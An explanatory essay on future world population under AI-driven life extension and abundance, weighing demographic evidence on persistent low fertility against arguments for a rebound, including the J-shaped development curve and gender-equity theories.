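# Will low birth rates last? Population under AI-driven longevity and abundance

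## Birth rates, length of life and population size

The size of the world's population depends on how many children people have and how long they live, while a single country's also depends on migration. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years worldwide, 8.4 years more than in 1995. Over roughly the same period, the average number of children per woman fell from more than three to 2.3. In more than half of all countries, birth rates are now so low that, without immigration, the population would eventually shrink.

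Some AI developers expect AI to make people far richer and to lengthen lives again, perhaps to twice their present length. Birth rates have mostly fallen as people have grown richer and lived longer, which suggests that they would stay low in such a world, but several arguments suggest they would not. Weighing these arguments requires a few ideas from demography and some sense of how likely much longer lives are.

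### The demographic transition

Demographers use this term for a country's change, usually over several generations, from having many births and many early deaths to having few of either. Death rates usually fall first. Birth rates stay high for some decades, so the population grows fast, and then they fall too and growth slows. *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* (Vogl, 2026) traces this sequence in Sweden, which has the world's oldest national vital statistics. Death rates there fell throughout the nineteenth century, but birth rates began to fall only near its end. Sweden gained roughly 50,000 people a year in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By the late twentieth century, births and deaths were about equal.

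The demographic transition began in Europe around 1800 and reached most other regions well into the twentieth century. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at just over 2 per cent a year and has slowed since.

Vogl concludes that falling child mortality led parents to have fewer births but did not reduce the number of children who survived. Today's small families therefore need some further explanation, and the main disputes about the future of fertility are about what that explanation is.

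### Counting births

The usual measure of birth rates is the total fertility rate, or TFR. Statisticians compute it by adding up the birth rates of women at each age in one calendar year. The result is the average number of children women would have if they experienced that year's birth rates at every age. The glossary of the UN Population Division's *Methodology of the United Nations population estimates and projections* (2024) adds that these women are hypothetical and that none of them dies early. The TFR can mislead because no actual woman lives her whole life in one calendar year.

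Completed cohort fertility avoids this problem because it measures the average number of children that women born in a given year have actually had by the end of their childbearing years. Its drawback is that the final figure for women born in 2000 will not be known until about 2050.

The TFR and completed family size differ when women change the age at which they have children. If every woman ends up with two children but the average age of mothers rises by a tenth of a year every year, some births move into the following year, and the TFR drops to about 1.8 for as long as the postponement continues. Demographers call this the tempo effect, and it can be large. Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng (2013), in *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world*, estimated completed family size for 37 developed countries and found that in many places with a TFR of 1.5, women were heading for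 about 1.8 children. In the worldwide calculations in *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, which use UN data, swings in the TFR likewise often had little effect on completed family size, and never a sudden one.

Postponement cannot explain low birth rates indefinitely, because women's fertile years run out. If yearly rates stay low for long enough, families must end up smaller. But a fall that has lasted only a few years may be a poor guide to how many children women will eventually have.

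Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation is the same size as the last. In rich countries it is about 2.1 children per woman. It exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and because a few girls die before they can become mothers. Early deaths are more common in poor countries, which raises the world figure to about 2.2.

### Two relations

Two pieces of arithmetic do most of the work in arguments about long-run population.

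In a stationary population, births equal deaths and the age structure stays constant. Its size equals yearly births times life expectancy. A school that admits 100 pupils a year and keeps each for six years has 600 pupils. Likewise, a world with 130 million births a year and a life expectancy of 75 years would have a stationary population of 9.75 billion.

Those are close to present numbers. The UN Population Division counts 4.7 million babies a year with mothers under 18, about 3.5 per cent of all births, which implies some 134 million births in total. Multiplying that by a life expectancy of 73.3 years gives a population of about 9.8 billion. The actual population in 2024 was only 8.2 billion, because fewer people were born 60 or 70 years ago than today, and more of them died young. As today's large young generations age, the number of old people will rise, and the population will grow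 even if women have no more than two children each.

Population momentum is growth or decline that continues after fertility changes because of the existing age structure. The UN Population Division attributes 79 per cent of the world's population growth through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to momentum. Momentum can also delay population decline for decades. China's total fertility rate fell below 2.1 more than three decades ago, Vogl notes, but deaths began to outnumber births only in the last few years.

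The second relation gives the growth rate that a population settles into if birth and death rates stay fixed. It needs two quantities. The net reproduction rate, *R*, is the number of daughters per woman who survive to the age of having children: the TFR, times the share of births that are girls, times a girl's chance of surviving to that age. The generation length, *T*, is the average age of mothers at the birth of their children, about 30 years. Then

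yearly growth rate ≈ ln(*R*) / *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Vogl derives the formula from stable population theory, the mathematics of populations whose birth and death rates do not change. For a quick estimate *R* is simply the TFR divided by the replacement level. The table applies this with a replacement level of 2.1 and a generation of 30 years.

| TFR | *R* | Long-run growth per year | Population halves or doubles in |
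|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.48 | −2.5% | halves in 28 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | −1.1% | halves in 62 years |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | −0.5% | halves in 135 years |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | 0 | stays constant |
| 2.5 | 1.19 | +0.6% | doubles in about 120 years |
| 3.0 | 1.43 | +1.2% | doubles in 58 years |

Over two centuries, a population averaging 1.5 children per woman would fall by nearly nine-tenths, while one averaging 1.8 would fall by less than two-thirds. The tempo effect therefore matters a good deal to forecasters, since it produces errors of about 0.3 children per woman.

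With today's TFR of 2.3 and a world replacement level of about 2.2, the formula gives underlying growth of only 0.15 per cent a year. Most of the growth still to come will be due to population momentum.

Years of life after childbearing do not enter the second relation. They increase population size through the first relation, but they do not change the long-run growth rate unless they also change how many children people have or when. Past gains in life expectancy did affect growth, because many of the lives saved were those of children, who grew up to become parents. Vogl calculates that when life expectancy doubled during the transition, the TFR had to fall by 47 per cent to keep growth from speeding up.

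### The UN's projection

In the UN's medium scenario, the standard forecast, world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN Population Division gives an 80 per cent chance that the peak will come within this century. These figures date from July 2024. New editions normally appear every two years, but in October 2026 the division still listed the 2024 revision as its flagship.

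The UN's projections of world population have fallen with each recent revision. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the 2019 revision had the population at 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing. The 2022 revision was the first to project a peak this century, at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 revision moved the peak to 2084 and just under 10.3 billion. Ten years before the 2024 revision, the UN put the chance of a peak this century at only about 30 per cent. It now puts the chance at 80 per cent, and such a large change in a decade is a reason for caution about the present figure. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast an even earlier peak.

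After the peak, population size depends mostly on small differences in fertility. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, summarises a separate set of scenarios that the demographer Samir KC has extended to 2300. His central scenario, with a long-run TFR of 1.75, peaks around 2080 and falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. The full set of scenarios ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

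The UN's projections also assume modest medical progress, with average life expectancy reaching 77.4 years in 2054. The UN runs thousands of simulated futures, and to cover the most extreme, its statisticians extended their life tables (schedules of the risk of death at each age) to a life expectancy of 115 years. Some people in the AI industry envision much longer lives than that.

### What AI developers hope for

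In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of AI systems that outperform Nobel laureates in most fields and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The systems would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data. Amodei forecasts that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, which he calls a "compressed 21st century".

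Amodei's argument for that speed is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If talent is scarce, having far more of it should speed up discovery, and Amodei guesses by a factor of ten or more. He doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

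One expected result is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei also raises the possibility of "escape velocity", where medicine adds years of life faster than people live them, but allows that biology may not permit it. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) used the phrase before the current AI boom and urged people to think about the social effects of lives without a fixed limit.

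The same scenario includes economic abundance, in which AI and robots make most goods and services very cheap and most paid work unnecessary. Amodei hopes to see billions of people leave poverty, but he is much less definite about how people would get an income once their labour had lost its value, and he concedes that every proposed arrangement has many possible problems. He also predicts that people will gain full control over reproduction, which may affect birth rates as much as the economic changes do.

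### What the mortality record supports

Amodei bases the doubling on an analogy with the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. Another doubling in a "compressed" century would be, in his phrase, "on trend". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that if one believes doubling the length of life would take 100 years of ordinary science, then AI might do it in five to ten.

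That premise is the weak point, because going from 40 to 75 added 35 years, while going from 75 to 150 would add 75. The second increase would continue the trend only if one compares ratios rather than years added. In the best sustained rise on record, which the demographers Oeppen and Vaupel described two decades ago, women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest rose by three months a year for 160 years. At that pace, adding 75 years would take three centuries.

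Life expectancy has risen more slowly in recent years. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 and found that gains had shrunk considerably. They concluded that "radical human life extension is implausible" in this century. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair highlighted their finding that average lifespan had increased but maximum lifespan had not.

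*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) gives the most substantial answer so far to whether human life expectancy is near a limit. It follows 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. Average gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days a year for men in the 1990s to 55 by 2018–19, and from 72 days to 35 for women. But the regions already in the lead kept improving at nearly their old rate, gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women in the 2010s. The slowdown was associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74. The researchers interpret it as a sign of problems in the lagging regions and see no evidence yet of a ceiling. These results are good evidence against the claim that humans are near a limit, but they give little support to the claim that lifespans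 will double, since even the leading regions' pace would add only 12 to 20 years in a century.

Forecasts by year of birth also show slower gains in life expectancy. In the countries with the highest life expectancy, it rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth from 1900 to 1938. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* forecasts a pace 37 to 52 per cent slower for people now alive, mainly because deaths at young ages are already so rare that preventing more of them would add little. When the researchers doubled the mortality improvements they assumed for the future, the gain rose only to 0.32 years per year of birth.

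All of this evidence comes from people whose ageing no treatment has slowed. It is therefore rather weak evidence about a treatment that works on ageing itself, though it is strong evidence about what ordinary medicine will achieve. Amodei grants that the methods would have to differ from those of the last century, but relies on the observation that long, smooth trends usually continue as new methods replace old ones. Whether this trend will continue depends more on biology than on demography.

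### Can anyone slow ageing yet?

No trial has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people, but researchers have extended the lifespans of animals. According to the essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. The 2025 article *The Geroscience Perspective on One Health* still describes the safety, efficacy and likely effect size of such drugs in humans as uncertain.

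It is also unclear how far lifespans can be extended. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* models a person free of every cause of ageing except the mutations that build up in the body's cells. Its baseline is negligible senescence, in which the risk of death no longer rises with age, and it sets that risk at the level of a 30-year-old. Adding the mutations lowers the median lifespan to between 146 and 194 years. The model excludes organ transplants and any repair of the mutations, so this range is not a final limit. Still, in this model, 150 is close to the lower end of what people could reach after medicine had eliminated nearly every other cause of ageing, which is a lot to achieve in ten years.

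Longer lives are not necessarily healthy ones. In the United States, healthspan, the years of life spent in good health, has lagged behind lifespan. The review *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* reports that between 1990 and 2016 men gained 4.5 years of life and women 2.4, but that about a quarter of the men's extra years and a third of the women's were years of poor health. The number of healthy years gained may matter more for birth rates than the total, because people would plan families very differently if they expected 30 more years of vigour rather than 30 more years of frailty.

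Proving that a treatment extends human life could take decades. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement of how fast someone is ageing, because it would let researchers test treatments without waiting for people to die. Barzilai (2026), in *Healthy life extension*, endorses a stricter rule that claims to have modified ageing should be backed by hard outcomes in mammals, not biomarkers alone. Hard outcomes take a long time to observe in humans. If 50-year-olds began taking a drug in 2035 that doubled their lifespan, lower death rates among them might be clear by the 2050s, but none of them could reach 150 before 2135. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it.

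## The case that low fertility lasts and the population shrinks

Forecasts of a shrinking world population rest almost entirely on low birth rates. The economists Geruso and Spears (2026) make the fullest case for such a forecast in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. Where birth rates have fallen low, they have not risen enough to stop the population from shrinking, and Geruso and Spears find no mechanism that would raise them that far. They conclude that persistent low fertility is likely, though uncertain.

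### The record by generation

Geruso and Spears rely on completed cohort fertility because government policies can change the yearly total fertility rate (TFR) a lot without changing lifetime births much. Romania is an extreme example from their article, cited in the Sex, Drugs and Economics blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026). The government banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable. The TFR rose briefly, but completed cohort fertility did not change.

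The central finding is that cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries, by Geruso and Spears's count, and no later cohort in any of them has reached 2.1. The data come from the Human Fertility Database, which collects birth statistics from countries with good records. In *Long-term population projections* (2024), Spears, Vyas and colleagues had earlier counted 27 such countries, looking at women born since 1950, and none had returned even to 2.

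Many accounts of the decline blame childlessness. If that were the whole explanation, it might be enough to help more people have a first child. Geruso and Spears test this by splitting cohort fertility into two parts:

cohort fertility = share of women who become mothers × average number of children per mother

Polish women born in 1958 had 2.20 children on average, and those born in 1978 had 1.51. The share who became mothers fell from 90 to about 78 per cent, which accounts for 0.28 of the drop. The average number of children per mother fell from 2.44 to 1.95, which accounts for the other 0.41. Across the 19 countries with enough data, smaller families account for 63 per cent of the fall over twenty years and childlessness for 37 per cent. In India, childlessness accounts for only 6 per cent of the gap between the districts with the highest and lowest fertility.

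The Polish mothers' average of 1.95 children is below replacement. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, find the same in many other populations. In those places, the population would eventually shrink even if childless women had as many children as mothers do.

### Why nothing holds fertility at two

Many people expect fertility to settle near two on its own, and for most of history something like that happened. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, notes that world population grew from about 231 million at the birth of Christ to 438 million in 1500, or roughly 1 per cent per generation. Births must therefore have stayed extremely close to replacement.

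Weil's explanation is the one Thomas Malthus gave in 1798. When most people live off a fixed amount of land, a larger population means less land for each person. The resulting poverty raises death rates and leads couples to marry later and have fewer children, so growth stops. If the population falls, the survivors have more land each, and growth resumes.

Neither half of that mechanism works in a rich country today. Income depends little on land, so a smaller population does not automatically make the survivors richer, and richer people now have far fewer children than Malthus's contemporaries did. Weil lists the changes that came with rising income. Schooling became more valuable, so parents spent more on fewer children. Families moved to cities, where children's work was worth less to the household. States took over the care of the old, religion weakened, women gained more say, and contraception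 became cheap and reliable. All of these changes pushed family size down, and it would be a coincidence if their combined effect stopped at 2.1 children per woman.

Weil also answers the intuition that two children "just feels right". American women born in 1960 averaged 2.0 children, but only 35 per cent of them had exactly two. Geruso and Spears write in *With a Whimper* that a couple can choose to have two children, but nobody chooses a country's average.

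Until 2000, the United Nations' main projections assumed that fertility in every low-fertility country would climb back to replacement. Weil cites the 1992 forecast for Japan, which had the TFR rising from 1.5 to 1.7 by 2020 and to 2.1 by 2050. The actual rate had fallen to 1.36 by 2019. In 2002 the UN switched to a long-run level of 1.85, which Weil considers almost as arbitrary. It kept using fixed targets until 2012, when it began estimating from past data how often fertility recovers. In 2004 it published projections to 2300 in which world population settled at about 9 billion. *Dimensions of global population projections* attributes that result to fertility assumptions that were all very close to replacement.

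*The demographic transition revisited* (2016), a cohort study of the whole fertility decline, likewise finds that the transition has not so far ended in a stable balance of low births and low deaths. Weil sees one possible way to hold fertility at replacement, which is for a government to want it badly enough to pay for it. He thinks a rich country could do this at less economic cost than a major war, although none has yet done so.

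### The arithmetic of decline

Any steady fertility rate below replacement keeps a population shrinking. At a total fertility rate of 1.4, each generation is 1.4/2.1, or two-thirds, the size of the one before. After ten generations, about 300 years, the population is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent, of its original size, so ten billion people would become about 170 million.

The table also starts with 10 billion people and adds two higher rates for comparison.

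| Generations | Years | TFR 1.4 | TFR 1.66 | TFR 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6.7 billion | 7.9 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 3 | 90 | 3.0 billion | 4.9 billion | 6.3 billion |
| 5 | 150 | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 10 | 300 | 170 million | 950 million | 2.1 billion |

After one generation the difference between 1.4 and 1.8 is modest. After ten it is twelvefold.

If each generation is *r* times the size of the last, and *r* stays below 1, the number of future births is also finite. The present generation and all later ones add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the present one. With some 134 million births a year, a 30-year generation has about 4 billion births. At a TFR of 1.66, *r* is 0.79, so the total is 4.8 times the present generation, or about 19 billion births, compared with about 120 billion people born so far.

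### Projections past 2100

Spears and colleagues do this calculation country by country with the cohort-component method, the standard way to forecast population. It divides each country's population by age and sex. For each five-year step, it ages everyone, subtracts deaths and adds the babies born to women of each age. Until 2100 they use the birth and death rates in the UN's 2022 medium projection. They leave out migration, which makes almost no difference to the world total.

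After 2100 the researchers choose the inputs themselves. Each country's birth rates move by 3 per cent every five years until its TFR reaches a common long-run level, which they set at various values from 1.0 to 1.8. Life expectancy rises to 100 years everywhere. The results describe what would happen if fertility took a given path, and the researchers assign no probabilities to the paths.

If the long-run TFR were 1.66, the American rate in 2020, about 26 billion more people would be born, and four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. The 26 billion exceeds the 19 billion above largely because the UN projects that world fertility will stay higher than 1.66 for the rest of this century. At 1.4, world population would drop to 1 billion by 2370. At 1.2, the present level in East Asia, it would reach 1 billion by 2340 and halve again in the following 40 years. The world would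 have more than 2 billion people for about 400 years in all.

The four-fifths figure changes fairly little with the assumed long-run fertility rate. *With a Whimper* puts the share of births already past at 77 per cent for a long-run TFR of 1.8 and 86 per cent for 1.0. The timing varies much more, with yearly births falling below 10 million around 2270 at a TFR of 1.0 and around 2660 at 1.8. The higher rate therefore leaves about 390 more years for something to change. Counting births also gives a baby who died in the Stone Age the same weight as someone who lives to 100, so the share of all years of human life already lived would be smaller.

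Spears and colleagues also model a recovery. If fertility starts rising to replacement in 2125, the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If the rise starts in 2175, it settles at 2 to 4 billion in scenarios where fertility had been low in the meantime. In the 1.66 scenario, each 30-year delay makes the final population 19 per cent smaller because it adds a generation of shrinkage. Returning to replacement stops the decline, but reversing it would take a period of fertility above replacement. Raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 years changes these results little, though the researchers did not test lives much longer than that.

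People can accept the forecast without seeing it as bad news, as the demographers Marois and Lutz (2026) do in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*.

### Why the next generation might also have few children

The persistence of low fertility so far would be better evidence about the future if there were a good explanation of why people are having fewer children. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) starts from Gary Becker's model, in which couples choose how many children to have given their income and the cost of raising them. It adds the social setting in which each cohort grows up, including norms about work, parenting and gender roles, and the other things people can do with their lives. It describes the change as "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to young adults' plans.

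Part of the change is that people now give up more to raise a child. Careers matter more to their sense of who they are, travel is easier, and there is far more to do at home on a screen. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 71 per cent of American adults rated a career they enjoy as very or extremely important to a fulfilling life, and 26 per cent gave that rating to having children. Parents are also expected to do more. In many rich countries they now spend more time and money on each child, and women have taken on paid work faster than men have taken on childcare.

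If this account is right, low fertility could sustain itself. People take cues from those around them, and Kearney and Levine cite a study in which workers had fewer births when their colleagues did. Someone whose friends are all childless gives up more of their social life by having a baby. Kearney and Levine also think people settle much of their life course early, so cheaper childcare at 35 comes too late to change much. Young American cohorts fit this pattern. Each has had fewer children by a given age than the one before, and the gaps now look too large to close. Spears and colleagues mention a similar idea, the "low fertility trap" described by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and others, in which norms and institutions adapt to small families and then keep families small.

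The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Kearney and Levine find that prices, incomes and family policies explain too little, and infer a broader cause. A single survey cannot show that priorities have shifted, because it has no earlier figure to compare with. Kearney and Levine also acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how much the decline of religion lowers fertility.

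The opportunity-cost account also fits some countries better than others. Indian fertility has fallen below replacement even though women there marry and have children young and relatively few do paid work. Spears and colleagues suggest that Indian parents may be having fewer children to invest more in each. Countries appear to reach low fertility for different reasons, which makes it harder to see what single change would reverse it everywhere, but also weakens any claim to know why it will last. If AI removed the need for paid work, careers would no longer be such a large part of the opportunity cost of having children.

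### How far the record can be trusted

The 24 countries with no return to replacement are weaker evidence than 24 independent cases would be, because most are in Europe and their birth rates fell in the same decades under similar influences. The count of 27 countries also covers only about one generation, from women born in 1950 to those born in the late 1970s, the latest cohorts with complete figures. The longest projections run for ten generations or more.

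The choice of 1.9 as the threshold also matters. American women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average, and those born in 1978 had 2.20. The United States is not on the list because it never fell below 1.9, but its increase shows that lifetime fertility in a rich country can rise by a fifth of a child in twenty years. The same rise would bring a country at 1.9 back to replacement but leave one at 1.5, about where many countries are now, well short. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) reports that many countries already below replacement a decade ago have since fallen further.

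Forecasters have also been badly wrong before. Between the world wars, fertility in many advanced countries was near or below replacement. Weil recounts that in 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein wrote that Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had entered "incipient decline", and that reversing it would be hard without "drastic governmental policies of an essentially totalitarian kind". The baby boom followed within a few years, without such policies. Prospect's *Too few people?* points out that demographers failed to predict both the boom and the later fall below replacement.

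The boom is the best historical reason to doubt this case, because births rose sharply after a long period of low birth rates, which surprised the experts. Geruso and Spears treat it as the one significant exception. But it was temporary, and birth rates in the same countries later fell below the levels Notestein had seen. A second boom is possible, but it would have to last much longer than the first to prevent the decline in the table.

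*With a Whimper* defends population forecasting by citing its past accuracy. The UN's 1968 projection of world population in 2000 was off by 4.6 per cent, and its 1990 projection for 2025 by 3.6 per cent. This defence is sound for forecasts a few decades ahead, since most of the people who will be alive then have already been born, but it does not extend to 2300. For that date, Spears and colleagues rely on a statistical forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, which gives a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will be below replacement. Any model fitted to the same few decades of low fertility may understate the remaining chance that fertility will be at or above replacement.

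Other doubts concern technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander argues mainly that "2100 is not a real year". He puts the chance that the world reaches that date without transformative AI or genetic engineering for intelligence at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, and considers forecasts that ignore both pointless. He also grants that ageing will cause trouble in some countries, but denies that low birth rates threaten humanity's survival. He expects the population to take centuries to fall below its present size, if it ever does. That timescale now looks too long, since a long-run TFR of 1.66 would probably bring the world from the UN's 10.2 billion in 2100 to below today's 8.2 billion within the 22nd century.

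In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Sumner is closer to the pessimists. The failed predictions of disaster by Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, made him distrust population forecasts. Yet he can't find a logical flaw in the present ones, and thinks the forces that lower fertility may intensify. He also thinks AI could create a point beyond which no social trend is predictable. If robots did nearly all the work, he has no idea whether births would fall even lower because people had so much to amuse them, or large families would become the centre of life because raising children was so cheap and pleasant.

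Geruso and Spears replied to this kind of argument in *With a Whimper*, before the latest advances in AI. They wrote that artificial wombs and robot nannies might come, but that nobody should be confident of having them within 300 years, and "depopulation could win the race". Their point about timing is less convincing now. The UN expects more people in 2100 than today, which would give the technology at least 75 years to arrive before the population falls below its current size, and the AI developers who expect abundance predict it within years or decades.

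Weil's argument holds up better. Fertility is above replacement in one of Sumner's two futures and below it in the other, and the difficulty of predicting the future is no particular reason to expect 2.1 births per woman. For the population to stabilise, something would have to tie births to deaths again, as scarce land once did, and neither Sumner nor Alexander suggests what that would be.

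## The case that prosperity brings birth rates back

Low fertility might be a stage that countries pass through. People who think so accept that rising incomes have cut births so far, but expect further progress to raise them again. They cite an upturn in births in the most developed countries, a theory about how couples share childcare, and an older argument that a shrinking population makes land and homes cheaper.

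### An upturn at the highest levels of development

In 2009 the demographers Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari reported in *Nature* that the relation between development and fertility had reversed at high levels of development. They measured development with the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme calculates from life expectancy, schooling and income per person on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 140 countries, with data up to 2005, countries with a higher HDI had lower fertility up to an HDI of about 0.86, and higher fertility above that.

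Demographers call this curve the J-shape because births fall a long way and then rise a little. The researchers thought development was likely to reverse the declines "even if we cannot expect fertility to rise again above replacement levels", as quoted in National Geographic's *Fertility rates climb back up in the most developed countries*.

In *High development and fertility*, Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari (2011) extended the data to 2008 and followed 30 countries over time, using a revised Human Development Index (HDI) whose values run about 0.05 lower. For each country, they found the year of lowest fertility while the HDI was between 0.80 and 0.85, and tracked fertility from then on. By 2008 the total fertility rate had risen in 22 of the 30 countries. It rose from 1.60 in 1978 to 1.91 in Sweden, from 1.74 in 1976 to 2.10 in the United States, and from 1.17 in 1995 to 1.46 in Spain. In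 the median country, a rise of 0.05 in the HDI went with 0.15 more children per woman.

Starting each country at its lowest point makes a later recovery easier to find. But the upturn also appeared in regressions that did not use this starting point and that controlled for fixed differences between countries and trends common to all of them. It weakened but did not vanish when Myrskylä and colleagues corrected for the tempo effect. Among women born in 1970, completed families were also larger in the most developed countries than in countries near the turning point. All of the increase came from births after age 30, while births to younger women kept falling.

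The upturn was small even in these results. The mean gain across countries was only 0.07 children per woman for each 0.05 rise in HDI, about half the median, because outliers such as Brunei pulled it down. With a more flexible curve, the TFR rose by 0.21 as the HDI went from 0.825 to 0.875, but by only 0.02 between 0.875 and 0.95.

### What happened after 2010

Births in rich countries then fell for a decade. Gaddy (2021), in *A decade of TFR declines suggests no relationship between development and sub-replacement*, repeated the analysis with data to 2018. In the 27 countries that had reached an HDI of 0.8 by 2000, fertility rose by an average of 0.108 children per woman between 2000 and 2010, then fell by 0.159 between 2010 and 2018. Apart from Israel, where fertility is exceptionally high, only Czechia and Germany had a noticeable increase in the second period. In a larger group of 40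 countries, a 0.05 rise in the HDI was associated with a fall of 0.03 children per woman, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Postponed births do not explain the fall, because tempo-adjusted rates, which correct for postponement, dropped in 21 of the 23 countries with data. Gaddy also used another measure of development, the Human Life Indicator, which combines how long people live with how equal their lifespans are. Fertility ranged from about 1.2 to 2.0 children per woman among countries at almost every high level of this indicator.

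Gaddy lists earlier objections to the upturn. John Bongaarts and Tomáš Sobotka found that fuller corrections for the timing and order of births made the increases negligible. Kenneth Harttgen and Sebastian Vollmer could not reproduce the result with the new HDI formula. Ron Lesthaeghe and Iñaki Permanyer argued that the upturn came from mixing two groups of countries. Northern and western Europe are richer and have higher birth rates than southern and eastern Europe, so a line through all the countries slopes upward. Within each group, more development did not bring higher birth rates.

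*Revisiting the J-shape* (Schubert, Dudel and colleagues, 2023) avoids the differences between countries by comparing American states from 1969 to 2018. When development was measured by the Human Life Indicator, fertility turned up only near the highest level any state had reached, and hardly rose even there. With the HDI, the curve bent in the opposite direction from a J. With life expectancy, the turning point came at about 117 years. That is so far outside the data that it is a by-product of the fitted curve, and it should not be read as a forecast for a society in which people live to 117.

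Schubert and colleagues nonetheless concluded that their results supported the J-shape, and the choice of measure clearly matters. They found no link between development and births after the recession of 2007–08. *Rethinking Fertility Trends in Developed Countries* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's summary of the published study, also limits the upturn to the years before 2010. After that, fertility fell in every state, whatever its level of development. Myrskylä helped make this revision to his own finding.

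The recession may be the reason, since people postpone children or decide against having them when their prospects are uncertain. But births did not recover after the crisis, though demographers had expected them to. Development could still have a weak positive effect, hidden by a stronger negative one. Even so, the relation between development and births held for only a decade or two, which is too short a time to base forecasts on.

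Even if the upturn came back, it would also be limited. Gaddy notes that Norway's HDI had reached 0.954 by 2019, and the scale stops at 1. At the median rate in the 2011 study, closing that gap would add about 0.14 children per woman. *Fertility in High-Income Countries* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2023) puts Norway's TFR in 2019 at 1.54, so a perfect score would raise it to about 1.7. The UN could raise the limits built into the index, as it did in 2010. But no country has come close to the wealth or length of life that some AI developers expect, so the index provides no evidence about births at those levels.

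### Sharing the care

The most developed theory of a recovery is about how men and women divide work. The demographer Peter McDonald argued in 2000 that fertility becomes very low when women gain equality in schools and jobs but not at home. The sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, later writing with Francesco Billari, described a similar unfinished change from male breadwinners to couples who share paid work and care.

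Schubert and colleagues set out the argument in two stages. At first, women enter education and employment while still doing most of the housework and childcare. Each child sets back a mother's career, and births fall. Later, men take on more at home, employers offer flexible hours, and governments provide childcare and parental leave. Having a child then sets back a woman's career much less, so couples can have the children they wanted. In surveys, people in rich countries have long said that they want more children than the TFR implies they will have.

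The theory therefore explains why births would fall with development and then rise, and why only some rich countries would recover. Myrskylä and colleagues tested it with the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap index, which measures differences between men and women in work, politics, education and health. After the turning point, births rose in all eight countries that scored above 0.75 and fell in every country that scored below 0.65. This explained why births had kept falling in the rich countries of East Asia, where women had careers but men did little at home.

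That comparison depends heavily on differences between regions. When Myrskylä and colleagues looked only at Europe, the link with gender equality was no longer statistically significant, partly because nearly every European country in the sample had seen an increase. The index is also a poor measure of who does the housework, which is the theory's main subject. The effects of policy have varied too. More childcare places may have raised births in Norway, while a similar expansion in Germany had no measurable effect, perhaps because Germans were less accepting of working mothers.

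The Nordic countries are the hardest evidence for the theory to explain, because they are among the most equal in the world and have generous leave and childcare. Max Planck Society's *Lifetime fertility on the rise*, a summary of forecasts made when births there were still high, called the lifetime number of children per woman in the Nordic and Baltic countries "remarkably stable". Since then, yearly rates have dropped a long way. Sweden's TFR fell from 1.91 in 2008 to 1.72 in 2019 and 1.67 in 2021. Finland's fell from about 1.9 in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019. Births held up or rose slightly in Denmark and Finland during the pandemic, but the fall then resumed. For 2024, the national statistics offices recorded about 1.43 in Sweden and 1.25 in Finland.

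Using data to 2018, Gaddy found no clear link between gender equality and the direction of fertility among the most developed countries, which reverses the 2011 result. Nordic women now in their thirties may have more children later in life than earlier generations did, but they would need a great many more to make up for rates this low.

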